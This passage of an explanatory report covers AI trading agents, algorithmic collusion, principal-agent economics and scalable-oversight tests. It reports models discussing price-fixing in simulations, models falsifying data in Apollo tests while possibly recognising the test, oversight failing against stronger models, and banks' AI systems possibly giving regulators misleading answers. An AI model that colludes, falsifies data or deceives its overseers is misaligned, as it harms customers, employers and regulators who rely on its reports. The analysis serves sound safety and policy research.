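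These results are weaker evidence about real markets than they first appear. Tsaknaki and colleagues took the highest volatility level from real data on Microsoft's shares, and at that level the program's profit could easily have been luck. The lower levels were 5.6 and 8.4 times smaller. The researchers also built the gap into the market themselves. They acknowledge that the reward the program received at each step favoured buying, and when they reversed its sign, the program sold first instead. Since the rules forced the program to close its position at the end, part of the pattern may have come from the reward and not from anything the program discovered about prices.

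### Collusion without communication

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a different way of beating a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders have some information about a share's true value. If they compete, each trades heavily on this information, and the price quickly moves towards the true value. If they all trade less on it, the price stays wrong for longer and they earn more in total. The traders are Q-learning programs, like the simulated fund investors described earlier, and they can't send each other messages.

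Economists can measure collusion by comparing the traders' profit with two extremes:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If the traders would earn 100 under competition and 120 as a perfect cartel, and they actually earn 115, the measure is 0.75. Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level even though nobody had told them to cooperate.

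Dou and colleagues found two explanations for the collusion. When prices revealed fairly clearly what the traders were doing, the programs learned to hold back and to punish any sign of heavy trading by trading heavily themselves for a while. When random trades made prices less revealing, the programs couldn't do this, but they still colluded by accident because they learned from unlucky results to avoid heavy trading, much as defaults discouraged the fund investors from staying. Dou and colleagues call this second route "artificial stupidity".

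The two explanations imply opposite effects of greater capability on collusion. A better learner would recover from bad luck, so it should be less prone to accidental collusion. But it might also be better at working out when to punish a rival to sustain collusion. Research on simple programs can't show which effect would be larger if far more capable models did the trading.

An inspector searching these traders' messages would find no secret agreement. The cartels that Claude Fable 5 formed in Andon Labs' simulations left more evidence, because the model discussed price-fixing in its written reasoning. In both cases the harm is steady, because other traders or customers get slightly worse prices. These experiments support the claim that AI can find profitable gaps in the rules, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

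### Would a smarter agent cost its employer more?

Economists have studied for decades what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for them. Robin Hanson used this research in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, to criticise the first part of Christiano's 2019 post. When the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than they need to be paid, and this extra income is called agency rent. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are better hidden, results are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily, but not that smarter agents make them worse, all else being equal. Most of their models already assume that agents are perfectly rational, and usually predict modest losses.

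Hanson suggested imagining a 12-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. The child may well be better off with more capable ministers, even though they understand far more than the child. Hanson accepted that AI might be different but thought people who claim it is should have to show why.

A textbook case helps to show where the modest losses come from. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard a miner works. A good result is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a good result, and shirking gives one-third. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner makes $1,000 on average. If the owner instead pays $100 for each good result, the miner works hard and the owner makes:

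2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433

Hard work produces $1,500 on average, so the owner keeps almost all of it. The miner's perfect rationality does no harm here, because the owner knows everything the miner might do and has set the bonus accordingly.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson challenged that assumption in a 2020 reply to Hanson. They searched the literature and spoke to several specialists in contracts, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas many accounts of AI disasters depend on an action that nobody expected.

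The gold mine can illustrate this objection. Suppose the miner thinks of digging out the pillars that hold up the roof, which the owner has never considered. This gives a 90% chance of a good result, a 5% chance of a poor one and a 5% chance that the mine collapses and costs the owner $40,000. If the work is no harder, the miner prefers it, because the average bonus rises from $67 to $90. The owner now makes:

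0.90 × $1,900 + 0.05 × $500 − 0.05 × $40,000 = −$265

A less imaginative miner would never have thought of the dangerous option. But the result follows entirely from including such an option and assuming the owner doesn't know about it. The calculation can't show how often such options exist. For the same reason, Carlier and Davidson expected people to learn little from models of this kind. Hanson replied that real employers often don't know what their staff could do, so economists would have had good reason to study this if it mattered much.

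Carlier and Davidson also objected that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions, so a finding about salespeople may not apply to AI. They considered agency rent too narrow a measure because it leaves out what agents later do with the wealth or influence they gain. A minister could save an ordinary salary for ten years and spend it on a coup without the ruler ever paying an unusual rent. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually high rents either.

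Hanson shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent costly. Carlier and Davidson show that the literature hardly covers the case people worry about, so the modest losses reported there offer little reassurance. They don't show that losses would be large, and they note that AI agents are easy to copy and that competition between the copies might reduce what any of them could gain.

Foster and Young's research on hedge funds, which neither side seems to have used, supports part of each argument. In their model, a manager who only mimics skill collects about half of a skilled manager's fees while adding nothing, so losses can be large even in an agency model with rational managers. But the mimic has no special ability. The losses occur because investors can't see what the fund owns, which is one of the factors on Hanson's list.

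### Tests with weaker overseers

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test situations that the older literature left out. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play games in which one model tried to oversee another. They measured strength with chess-style Elo ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were rated 400 points above its overseer. A chess player with that advantage scores about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game and 9% to 14% in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code.

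These games are the closest thing to a direct test of Carlier and Davidson's objection. The results suggest that a gap in ability can matter a great deal, but that how much it matters depends on the task. However, the games forced one side to work against the other, and most business agents have no instruction to deceive their employers. The results show how well oversight might work if an agent tried to deceive its employer, but not how often agents would try.

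Rauba and colleagues argue that economists' methods apply to groups of AI agents, including groups where one AI supervises others. The supervising agent can't see everything its subordinates have read, can't interpret their internal calculations and may not receive their full reasoning. The researchers suggest borrowing remedies from economics, such as better monitoring and tests that reveal an agent's true aims before it gets a job. Their position paper gives reasons to use the framework but doesn't measure any losses.

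Evidence from recent models also counts against a simple link between capability and misconduct. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Apollo thought Astra might have recognised that it was being tested. Developers train newer models to behave better as well as perform better, so comparing releases can't isolate the effect of capability. An experiment could isolate it by keeping the employer and reward the same, varying only the strength of the agent's model, and measuring the employer's losses, including those from rare events.

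### What speed and capability offer defenders

The same improvements can help the people who look for hidden risk. An AI auditor could read all of a manufacturer's supply contracts every night and list the parts that now have only one supplier. If an agent makes its decisions 100 times faster and a monitor also reacts 100 times faster, the loss before the monitor intervenes stays the same:

(100 × rate of loss) × (reaction time / 100) = rate of loss × reaction time

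Faster monitoring helps only with the parts of a response that a machine can speed up. If a manufacturer needs six months to approve a new supplier, detecting the problem in a second still leaves it exposed for six months. Fast responses can also be wrong, as they were at Knight Capital, so it should be easier for the monitor to block an order than to rewrite the ordering system.

Simulation may be the defenders' greatest advantage. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that people in finance don't reveal how they would react to a crisis and probably don't know. They propose that regulators connect their own AI systems to those of banks and ask how each would respond to a given shock. Regulators could add up the answers, tell the banks' systems the likely result, and ask again until the answers stopped changing. They would then learn about a rush to sell before it began.

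A deployed model suits this kind of question better than a human trader does. Its parameters usually stay fixed until the developer updates it, whereas a trader may become reckless after a good year or panic after a bad one. An update would make the model's earlier answers out of date, and so might anything it has stored in memory since giving them.

Banks could also train their systems to give misleading answers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect some to claim that disaster will follow unless the regulator helps them, as banks already do in a crisis. They suggest putting the same question to several systems and varying the wording, which makes a false answer harder to maintain. They think regulators are currently falling behind because private firms spend so much more on AI.

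Even a well-funded defender would have few past disasters to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in about one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. An AI auditor that has studied every ordinary day may therefore be least reliable in a crisis, when it matters most. It can still count the factories that depend on one supplier, because that doesn't require predicting when a fire will shut the supplier down.
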